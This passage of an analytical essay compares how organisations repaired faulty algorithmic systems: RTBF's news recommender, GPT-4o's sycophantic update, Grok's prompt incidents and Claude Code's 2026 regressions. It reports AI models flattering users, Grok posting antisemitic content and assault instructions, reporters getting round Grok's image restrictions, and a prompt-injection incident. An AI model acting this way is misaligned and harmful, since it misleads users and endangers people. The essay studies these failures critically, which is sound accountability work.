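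The filters are also poorly suited to the MR example. Each article about the party may be suitable, and the problem comes from showing one after another. RTBF could exclude party politics from recommendations altogether, but it would be better to change the part in brackets, for instance by lowering an article's score if it closely resembles the last few the reader saw.

### Patching as a strategy

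Carillon calls the two longer repairs "patching strategies" because they left the recommender's overall structure unchanged. He argues that the repairs at RTBF removed visible symptoms while strengthening the recommender's position in the organisation, and that nobody used the breakdowns to reconsider whether such an algorithm should help decide what news people see.

His evidence about the managers' motives is good, because he sat in their meetings. The managers worried that a failure would give opponents an easy argument against the project, and they spoke of winning over even the most sceptical colleagues. While fixing the timeliness problem, RTBF promoted its recommenders to staff and the public as tools that served its public mission and assisted editors. Editors could raise problems in the committee, but only within limits that protected the system's basic structure.

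The approach worked, at least for the managers. Editors began to ask for data on the best times to publish and proposed that the recommender favour longer articles, timeless pieces and local news. Meetings moved on to other subjects, such as generative AI and a fully personalised page, and the remaining technical faults became routine maintenance. Carillon calls this the closing of a black box, meaning that people came to use the system's results without asking how it produced them. That is convenient in daily work, but it also means fewer people are likely to question a recommendation that is subtly wrong.

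His evidence about the editors is weaker. He acknowledges that most of his data came from supporters of the project and that the views of journalists and unions are only partly represented. The editors' growing involvement suggests that some changed their minds, but others may have stopped objecting because they thought they had lost.

### Did the fourth repair correct the cause?

The project managers blamed both of the longer breakdowns largely on the editors' absence during development. If they were right, the fourth repair addressed a cause, because editors helped write the rules and gained a veto over individual articles. Carillon would answer that editors had stayed away because the system threatened their authority over the news, and that the veto did not let them challenge the system's basic logic. Both points seem correct. The repair made bad recommendations less likely but did not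 settle who should rank the news.

Carillon's definition also makes his conclusion easier to reach. He counts a repair as transformational only if it meant abandoning the project or completely reconfiguring the recommender and its role in editorial work, and by that standard almost every repair is a patch. By a less demanding standard, a new veto would count as a change to the organisation, and the fourth repair would be partly transformational. The timeliness repair fits his description of a patch better, because the editors gained seats on a committee but had little part in teaching the algorithm.

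The claim that nobody examined the system's basis needs qualifying, because RTBF also answers to a government. The Fédération Wallonie-Bruxelles (2022), the authority for Belgium's French-speaking community, adopted a new management contract with RTBF in December 2022, while Carillon was doing his fieldwork. The contract requires a recommendation algorithm that favours the discovery of varied, high-quality content over emotionally gripping content, without steering users away from what interests them. Human editorial choice must continue to play an important role. RTBF must also evaluate the algorithm every year, correct possible biases, publish a report of the evaluation with commercial secrets removed, and send the full report to the media regulator.

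So someone outside the project asked what the algorithm was for. But the contract requires RTBF to develop a recommendation algorithm, which settles the question the union's cartoon had raised. RTBF might still have dropped the news recommender and kept the one on its streaming platform, but it could hardly have given up algorithmic recommendation altogether.

Later evidence is mixed. The CSA's *Avis relatif au contrôle de la RTBF pour l’exercice 2024* (2025), the media regulator's annual review, describes a personalised news page that still depends heavily on past behaviour. One part combines the user's history with current trends, and another picks unread articles from the categories the user visits most. A third offers local news by postcode, much as the editors had proposed. The CSA praised RTBF for developing an algorithm that promotes discovery and setting rules to categorise content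 by its metadata, so RTBF seems to have worked on the neglected labels after Carillon left.

The CSA also found that RTBF had met both of the contract's targets for recommendations. These require RTBF to measure how well the algorithm promotes certain content and to let users see the preferences that influence their suggestions. RTBF could meet both without showing that reading history is a good basis for choosing news. The yearly evaluation is a better opportunity to ask whether it is, provided that the people who write it are free to say no.

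### Whose values, and whose breakdown

A small repair can change what a system is for. In *Maintenance of Value and the Value of Maintenance*, Steinert (2024) argues that philosophers of technology focus too much on design, as if a technology's values were fixed when it leaves the designer, and that maintenance can preserve or change those values. One of his examples is an algorithm whose maintainers replace only the components that produce biased results. Carillon would probably call that a patch, but it could make the algorithm considerably fairer. Conversely, engineers could rewrite a recommender from scratch and still design it to maximise clicks.

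Steinert also distinguishes the values that designers intend from those that a technology realises in use. RTBF intended its recommender to serve the public, but in use it offered stale news and, in one case, hurtful suggestions. The fourth repair brought the realised values closer to the intended ones by letting sensitivity override similarity, though it did less for diversity, as the MR example shows. Steinert proposes "responsible maintenance", which involves asking what people maintain, who maintains it, and which values they sustain or change. His chapter is conceptual, and he calls for case studies. Carillon's case study is useful because it shows that the answers to these questions can differ from one repair to the next.

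Somebody has to decide that a system is broken before it is repaired. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala ask who has the power to make that decision, and whether the available repairs influence it. At RTBF, a complaint led to a repair when staff could restate it as a technical fault, such as a missing date check. The union objected to the digital strategy as a whole, and no patch could have resolved that objection.

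The breakdown over the suicide reports is harder to judge. The recommendations distressed staff, and RTBF had good reason to stop them. But it also wanted to protect its reputation, and a critic might argue that articles about workplace abuse were relevant to those reports. A broadcaster that covers its own affairs has a conflict of interest when it decides which links are inappropriate. Someone outside the chain of command, such as an ombudsman, would be better suited to review such exclusions.

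Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala also recall the political theorist Langdon Winner's suggestion that people might refuse to repair a technology for a while to see how it affects them and whether they want it. RTBF had a chance to do something similar when it switched the recommender off. It could have compared what people read during those days with what they read before, and asked editors and readers whether they missed the recommender.

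### One more rule for a chatbot

Developers often correct a chatbot by adding or deleting a sentence in its system prompt, as xAI did with Grok in 2025. A less serious case at OpenAI is easier to compare with RTBF's because OpenAI made both a quick patch and a deeper repair.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Investigators later noticed that the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, which made the word nearly 80 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The cause was a reward signal, a score used in training to make the model produce some outputs more often. This signal was meant to encourage the Nerdy style, but it usually gave higher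 scores to answers with creature words.

OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to answers without it. Some of the model's own outputs then became examples for later fine-tuning, which probably reinforced the habit. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent.

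Like the flag at RTBF, that instruction was quick to add and dealt with the symptom people had noticed, but it left the underlying tendency in place. A prompt instruction is less reliable than the flag, though, because a model may ignore it or apply it too broadly, while the flag works outside the recommender and blocks an article directly. An output filter would be a closer equivalent to the flag.

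Carillon's claim about strategy is harder to apply to OpenAI's case. He had evidence from meetings that managers used repairs to win over opponents, but a line in a prompt isn't evidence of that. OpenAI's account presents the investigation as a success that produced new tools for auditing models, but it also describes a repair to the training itself. That repair came too late to help the model already trained, and the prompt line was a reasonable stopgap for it.

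Maintainers can check how much a system still depends on its patches by removing them from a test copy. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instructions about goblins, so users can see how often goblins reappear in its output. RTBF could also run its recommender privately without the filters and have editors count the suggestions they would have blocked. If that number stayed high year after year, RTBF would have a good reason to redesign the part that chooses the articles.

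## Two chatbot changes withdrawn in 2025: GPT-4o and Grok

The reward signal behind the goblins did little harm, but in April 2025 a different one helped make GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also had to withdraw changes that year to Grok, its chatbot that answers users on the social network X. In May Grok began raising "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, and in July it praised Hitler. OpenAI had changed its model's weights through training, while xAI said it had changed only the instructions given to Grok.

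### How training made GPT-4o more flattering

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model pleases its users at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's fullest account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. The update was a regression by OpenAI's own standard, because the company's Model Spec discourages sycophancy and the previous version had shown less of it.

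OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small adjustments to the training separately and then combined them in a single model. Part of this training uses a set of reward signals to score the model's answers. Different signals measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it.

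The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

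An invented example shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this. A user asks for an opinion on a flawed business plan, and the model can answer candidly or flatter the user. Four signals score both answers.

| Reward signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Candid answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal (accuracy and the Model Spec) | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | 4 | 7 | −3 |
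| Fit with the user's remembered views | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Similarity to recent popular answers | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| **Total** | **23** | **24** | **−1** |

The candid answer leads by 6 points with the primary signal alone. It still leads by 3 or 4 if the developers add any one of the other signals, and by 1 or 2 if they add any two. The flattering answer wins only when they add all three, and training then makes flattery more likely. Every signal and every pair of signals would pass a test that records only the winner, but recording the size of the lead would show it shrinking with each addition.

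The real update was more complicated. OpenAI has named only the clicks as a new reward signal, so memory and recent data may have contributed in some other way. It also called its diagnosis an early assessment.

### Why OpenAI released the update

Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions. But none of those in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so they would probably have missed the model flattering someone who asked for an honest opinion.

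OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. These users seemed to like the new version. This was weak evidence that the model was good for them, because the test relied partly on the same kind of clicks that the training had rewarded. The test was also poorly suited to detecting harm that builds up slowly. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

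The best warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh this vague objection against good test results and satisfied users. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, and Naur would expect them to recognise that something doesn't fit before they can explain why. The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, and few updates would reach users if every uneasy feeling stopped a release. But OpenAI could have asked the testers to pick out the conversations that bothered them and had other staff judge those conversations against the Spec.

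The mistake was also more serious because people's use of ChatGPT had changed. OpenAI wrote that people were asking for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that it hadn't been paying particular attention to this. Flattery that is mostly harmless when someone shares a poem could be dangerous when they share a plan to stop taking medication.

### The rollback and the new release rules

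OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Some users had the flawed version for up to five days.

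The rollback presumably removed the update's useful changes along with the harmful ones. Finding out which change caused the harm is much harder than rolling back. To test one change properly, the developers would have to retrain the model without it, and if the changes interact, they might have to try several combinations.

The independent researcher Simon Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but was much happier with the longer one of 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. The longer explanation describes the process in unusual detail, but it omits the weights of the reward signals and the test results, so outsiders can't check the diagnosis.

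OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when the measurements look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Expert testers' impressions count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who have agreed to give direct feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

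The first rule addresses the decision that went wrong in April, but it doesn't specify how strong an expert's unease must be to stop a release. OpenAI also still has commercial reasons to release a model that users like.

### Grok's prompt in February and May 2025

A system prompt is much easier to change than a model's weights. In February 2025 users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". But it is predictable that a new employee might misunderstand the culture, and at the time nothing seems to have prevented one from changing a public chatbot's instructions without anyone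 else's approval.

xAI removed the line after users complained. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump nevertheless stayed milder than before, and suggests that xAI may have been influencing the model by other means, such as fine-tuning. Ordinary model updates or different search results could also explain it. When someone asked for more openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

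By May xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but someone bypassed it. The unauthorised edit was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or a picture of a dog.

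xAI promised three things. It would publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not edit a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't name the employee, publish the wording of the edit or explain how the person had avoided the review.

Those omissions left room for suspicion. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out that Musk often shared claims about violence against white South Africans. VentureBeat could not tell whether the change was a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's protest or a failed experiment. Grok's replies to users blamed a "rogue employee", but a language model has no special access to information about who edited its prompt. Its replies also described the supposed instruction. Those descriptions are slightly better evidence, since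 a model can sometimes repeat its prompt, but it can also make one up, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* warns.

xAI gave no time for the end of the incident. Grok appeared to work normally the next day, at least on South Africa. That same day, however, it cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder thinks this may have been a side effect, because the edit reportedly also told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives. xAI did not confirm a connection.

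### Old instructions return in July

In June Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that xAI had completely rewritten the published prompt by 6 July. In the new version, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

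At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated software that prepares Grok's input. By xAI's account, which *Groks instructies* reproduces, the update accidentally added old instructions that the company no longer used. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". It also told users how to break into the home of Will Stancil, an attorney who often posts on X, and assault him. xAI noticed the bad answers that morning and disabled Grok on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

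To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time to see what changed, and blamed three of the old instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another was to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third was to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. These are fairly ordinary requests in a thread about football, but in a thread full of hatred they amount to telling the model to join in. As with the reward signals, somebody who checked each instruction separately, or tried them all only in friendly conversations, could easily have missed the danger.

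xAI deleted the old instructions and reorganised the software. It then tested Grok again on simulated copies of the threads that had caused trouble, and added monitoring and further checks before release. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) dates the company's apology and explanation to late on Friday, 11 July.

### Was the prompt really the cause?

xAI's explanation fits the timing of the incident, but outsiders could not confirm it. When Willison first wrote about the posts on 10 July, he suspected the new line about politically incorrect claims. After xAI's explanation appeared, Willison noted that the instruction about offending people had never been in the company's published prompts. xAI had promised in May to publish them so that the public could review every change, and the public record turned out to lack the text that mattered most.

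Some of the old instructions were already public, though. They included several sentences describing Grok as extremely sceptical of mainstream authority and media, which Saeedy also quotes from the prompt that xAI published in May. This supports xAI's claim that the text came from an earlier version, but it isn't evidence about the three instructions that xAI blamed.

xAI also removed the line about politically incorrect claims on the evening of 8 July, although its later explanation did not list that line as a cause. It may have been a sensible precaution. It is also possible that the new line and the old instructions had a worse effect together than either had alone. xAI could settle this by running the same threads with neither, with each and with both, but it published only the conclusions of its experiments.

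The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, objected more fundamentally that it was credulous to blame the prompt, because a small change of prompt would not push other companies' models into Nazism. xAI maintained that the fault was independent of the underlying model. Both could be partly right, since a prompt can trigger behaviour that better training would have made hard to trigger. If Bicking is right, deleting the instructions ended the incident but left Grok vulnerable to other badly worded instructions. Giving the same instructions and threads to several companies' models would be a fairly easy way to test his claim.

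### Permission to edit the system prompt

The promise to review employees' prompt edits was a reasonable response to the events of May, but it might not have prevented those of July, when a change to other software altered what the model received. A reviewer who reads only the prompt file cannot see text that a program adds later. It is safer to review the complete text that reaches the model, and to apply the rules on who may change it to everyone who can edit the programs that assemble it. Willison also criticised xAI for publishing its prompts by hand and recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes into use.

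Internal review does little to stop changes that a company's leaders want. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the New York Times compared Grok's answers under successive prompts. By 11 July, prompt updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers on social issues such as abortion still leaned left, so the prompts had limited influence. The edits were probably authorised, and whether they made Grok more or less aligned depends on the standard used. xAI said it wanted truthful answers, but an outsider can reasonably ask whether an edit that followed the owner's complaint about one answer served that aim.

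Text on the web can also affect a chatbot that searches it, even though the people who wrote that text have no permission to edit the chatbot's prompt. xAI released Grok 4 the day after it switched off the bot on X. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, found jokes about the earlier incident and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. By 15 July xAI had added instructions telling Grok to reason independently and to distrust outside sources about its own identity. The surname problem resembles the feedback in hospital data, because one model's mistakes had become part of the next model's input.

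The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok 4's prompt also permitted politically incorrect statements. xAI had just removed such a permission from Grok 3. Perhaps xAI thought the newer model could handle it. If xAI overlooked Grok 4's prompt, the fix was incomplete in the same way as the Patriot's clock correction.

### Comparing the reversals

| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
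|---|---|---|---|
| Cause, according to the company | Several training changes that together weakened the primary reward signal | An unauthorised edit to the prompt | A software update that added old instructions |
| Detection | Vague doubts among testers before release; user feedback and internal monitoring afterwards | Users and journalists reported odd answers | xAI noticed bad answers the next morning |
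| Time to reversal | About three days to a prompt patch and five to a full rollback | No end time published; apparently normal the next day | 16 hours until xAI switched the bot off |
| Disclosure | Two explanations within eight days of the first release; no reward weights or test results | A short statement the next day; no name and no wording | The wording, three days later; the instructions it blamed were missing from the published prompts |

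xAI's shorter times are not good evidence of better monitoring. Grok posted its answers in public, and anyone could see that praise for Hitler was a fault. GPT-4o flattered people in private conversations, and many of them enjoyed it. xAI also let at least three hours pass between noticing the problem on the morning of 8 July and switching Grok off, even though it had promised in May to monitor the bot around the clock.

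Training and prompt edits fail in different ways. Training takes time and usually involves several tests, but its effects are hard to trace afterwards. One employee can edit a prompt in minutes, sometimes without any test, but engineers can later remove its sentences one by one to find the one that caused the problem. Correcting that sentence is usually quick, which is also why both companies used prompts for emergency repairs, OpenAI while it prepared the rollback and xAI when Grok 4 misbehaved.

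### Measuring sycophancy after the rollback

The rollback restored a model that still flattered people fairly often. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reports OpenAI's own figures for its successor, GPT-5. In tests designed to detect sycophancy, 14.5% of GPT-4o's answers were sycophantic, compared with under 6% of GPT-5's. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying subscribers.

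In November, Georgetown Law (2025) argued that OpenAI's promise to define, measure and reduce harmful responses with help from mental health professionals raised more questions for parents and policymakers. Some users still complained in 2026 that ChatGPT flattered everybody. TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* describes five attempts to make it do so, which left the reporter with a different impression. Five tests by one person can't settle the matter, and neither can complaints on social media, because people seldom post about ordinary answers.

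A broader comparison is less encouraging than OpenAI's figures. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study of 50 well-known behaviours that researchers had reported in language models between late 2022 and late 2025. The Stanford researchers gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared, after an average of about 16 months, and the newest models almost never invented references. But three behaviours, including sycophancy, had become stronger.

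The Stanford study's finding is compatible with OpenAI's figures, which compare two of its own models on its own tests, while the study looks for a trend across many models. The finding counts against the idea that sycophancy will fade as models become more capable. Invented references annoy users who notice them, which gives developers good reason to remove them. Many users like flattery, so complaints put less pressure on developers to reduce it.

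An overall rate can also hide large differences between topics. In a passage from May 2026 that Willison quotes, Anthropic reported how often its model Claude was sycophantic when people asked for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude kept its position when challenged and gave praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

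The overall rate therefore depends on what people talk about. Suppose a model is sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 5% of all others. If a tenth of its conversations are about relationships, the overall rate is 7%. If that share grows to three tenths, the rate rises to 11% with no change to the model. A company that tracks sycophancy over several years needs separate figures for each topic, or it may mistake input drift for a regression.

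### Grok's restrictions under outside tests

xAI's later restrictions on images gave outsiders a clearer chance to test a fix. In the summer of 2025 xAI had introduced an image generator with a mode for adult content, and around the end of the year people used Grok to undress women in photographs. On 14 January 2026 the company announced measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The restriction applied to every user on X, including paying ones, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

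A week later, *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that a think tank had analysed user-generated content in mid-January and found that most of it showed nudity or sexual activity. The company had not restricted nudity as such, so a direct test of the restrictions is more informative. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters asked Grok for sexualised images, sometimes warning it that the people in them did not consent.

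Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a second. The samples are too small to establish that Grok improved between rounds. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

The restriction reduced the number of sexualised images produced by Grok's public account on X, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. But the private chatbot continued to make them. xAI had fixed the problem mostly where the public could see it, so testing only the public account would have made the fix look far more effective than it was.

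Grok's offensive posts also recurred in August 2026, when the chatbot falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) links these posts to prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that the model reads.

Puri (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States* that Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and affiliated companies in November 2026, alleging that Grok had produced sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults despite promised safeguards. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports a similar suit, which names Musk personally and alleges that warnings from staff were ignored. If New Mexico can prove this, the records should show who received those warnings and who had the authority to act on them.

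## Three overlapping changes to Claude Code in 2026

For about six weeks in the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with the model Claude, complained that it had become forgetful, careless or less intelligent. The symptoms differed from user to user. Anthropic had a harder problem than xAI had when Grok praised Hitler, because xAI could see within hours that something was wrong and roughly when it had started. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three separate changes.

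Claude Code edits files and runs commands for its users. Fortune (2026) describes it as popular with both solo developers and engineering teams at large companies. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, and Anthropic had not changed the models' weights.

### Less thinking by default

Before Claude answers, it can write out its reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking. An effort setting controls how much thinking it does. More thinking usually improves the result, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. Anthropic set the default to high when it released the model Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February. Some users then waited so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium on 4 March.

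Anthropic made this trade deliberately, after its own tests showed that medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and it told users about the change in a dialog. Users soon began to complain. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, either because they were content or because people rarely change a default. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the change, and it later called the original decision the wrong tradeoff.

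The reversal was not complete on that date. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the release of 7 April restored high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who connect through the API or a cloud platform. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans did not get it back until version 2.1.117, as NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117* records. Anthropic says it had resolved all three issues by 20 April, in version 2.1.116.

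Medium effort can suit some models. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives it as the default for that later model, which may need less thinking to do equally well.

### How Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the reasons for earlier edits are available to the model at each turn. Anthropic's servers cache a processed copy of this history to avoid reprocessing the same text. They delete the copy after a period of inactivity. If the user comes back later, the servers have to process everything again, which uses up some of the user's allowance.

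On 26 March Anthropic tried to make such returns cheaper and faster. The change worked as follows:

1. A user leaves a session idle for more than an hour, and the cached copy expires.
2. When the user returns, Claude Code tells the API to drop all the reasoning except the most recent block. The servers have to process the conversation afresh anyway, so a shorter one saves work.
3. Claude Code should then have stopped dropping reasoning. Because of a bug, it repeated the instruction at every turn for the rest of the session.
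4. Each new block of reasoning therefore pushed out the one before it. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, that counted as a new turn, and Claude lost even its reasoning about the current task.

Suppose a session contains ten blocks of reasoning when its user goes to lunch. The first request after lunch should include only the tenth. Two turns later, the model should have the tenth, eleventh and twelfth, but the bug left it with only the twelfth. It still had a record of its actions but not its reasons for them, much like Naur's group B with its inherited compiler. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

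The bug also defeated the purpose of the change. A cached copy is useful only if the new request begins with the same text, and removing old reasoning altered that text at every turn, so the servers kept reprocessing the conversation. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported their allowance running out unusually fast.

Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The public release notes for that version list dozens of fixes but omit this one, so users had to wait almost two weeks for an explanation. Anthropic told Fortune that it had documented the causes "in full". That is a fair claim about the mechanism, but Anthropic has not published how many sessions the bug affected.

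### A word limit in the system prompt

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tends to write more than its predecessor. To shorten its output, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions.

While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic says the harm came from the instruction combined with other prompt changes, as with Grok's old instructions. Anthropic had made the edit because of a habit of one new model, but it also reached users of two older models.

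### Why reviews, tests and staff use missed the faults

Anthropic began investigating in early March but couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The overlap between the changes made diagnosis harder. The table shows which changes affected two kinds of subscriber who used Opus 4.6, kept the default settings and installed updates promptly.

| Dates in 2026 | Team subscriber | Max subscriber |
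|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium effort | Medium effort |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium effort, lost reasoning | Medium effort, lost reasoning |
| 7–9 April | Lost reasoning | Medium effort, lost reasoning |
| 10–15 April | None | Medium effort |
| 16–19 April | Word limit | Medium effort, word limit |

Only sessions resumed after a long break lost their reasoning, so two colleagues on the same plan could also disagree about whether anything was wrong. Anyone who compared complaints just before and after 7 April might have concluded that restoring high effort didn't help, because Max subscribers had not yet received it and resumed sessions were still losing their reasoning. There were also many other possible causes to consider, since Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists 38 releases from 4 March to 20 April.

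Employees didn't notice the reasoning bug in their own use because many of them ran internal builds with features still under test. An internal-only experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

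The faulty code had also passed several human and automated reviews. The bug came from the interaction between Claude Code, the API and the thinking feature, so a reviewer who saw only one of them was unlikely to spot it. Anthropic later gave its AI code reviewer the old changes along with the other relevant code. The reviewer found the bug when using Opus 4.7 but not when using Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't report how many false warnings the reviewer raises about harmless changes.

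Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case. In the blog post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) mentions having 11 such sessions open and probably spending more time prompting in them than in new ones. The trigger was therefore rare in Anthropic's tests but routine for at least one user. A test that opens a fresh session and finishes within minutes will never find such a bug. The Patriot's clock error likewise depended on how long the system had been running.

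### The infrastructure bugs of 2025

Anthropic had published a similar report seven months earlier. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. The bugs were in the systems that run Claude, and the model's weights were again unchanged.

The first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of those requests on 5 August. A routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

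The third shows what can happen when someone removes an old patch. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for a fault that sometimes discarded the likeliest next word. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the likeliest words. The first repair was incomplete too. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status updates, lists this bug as resolved on 9 September and adds three days later that it also affected Opus 3.

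McAllister gives several reasons for the slow diagnosis. The evaluations missed the problem because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which it had gone wrong. The bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic had no clear way to connect users' reports with recent infrastructure changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately link them to that day's traffic change. The 2025 and 2026 reports explain the causes of the problems equally clearly, but the 2025 report is better evidence of scale because it gives the share of requests affected. The 2026 report's only figure for the damage is the 3% drop.

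### What an outside audit could establish

Before Anthropic explained the faults, a user named Stella Laurenzo published an audit of Claude Code on GitHub. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* reports that it covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted by benvanik (2026), gives the same totals and says that Claude wrote the analysis from one user's logs for 30 January to 1 April.

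The logs show that until 12 February Claude read 6.6 files for every file it edited, and from 8 to 23 March it read 2.0. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. These measures are sensible because a careful programmer reads code before changing it.

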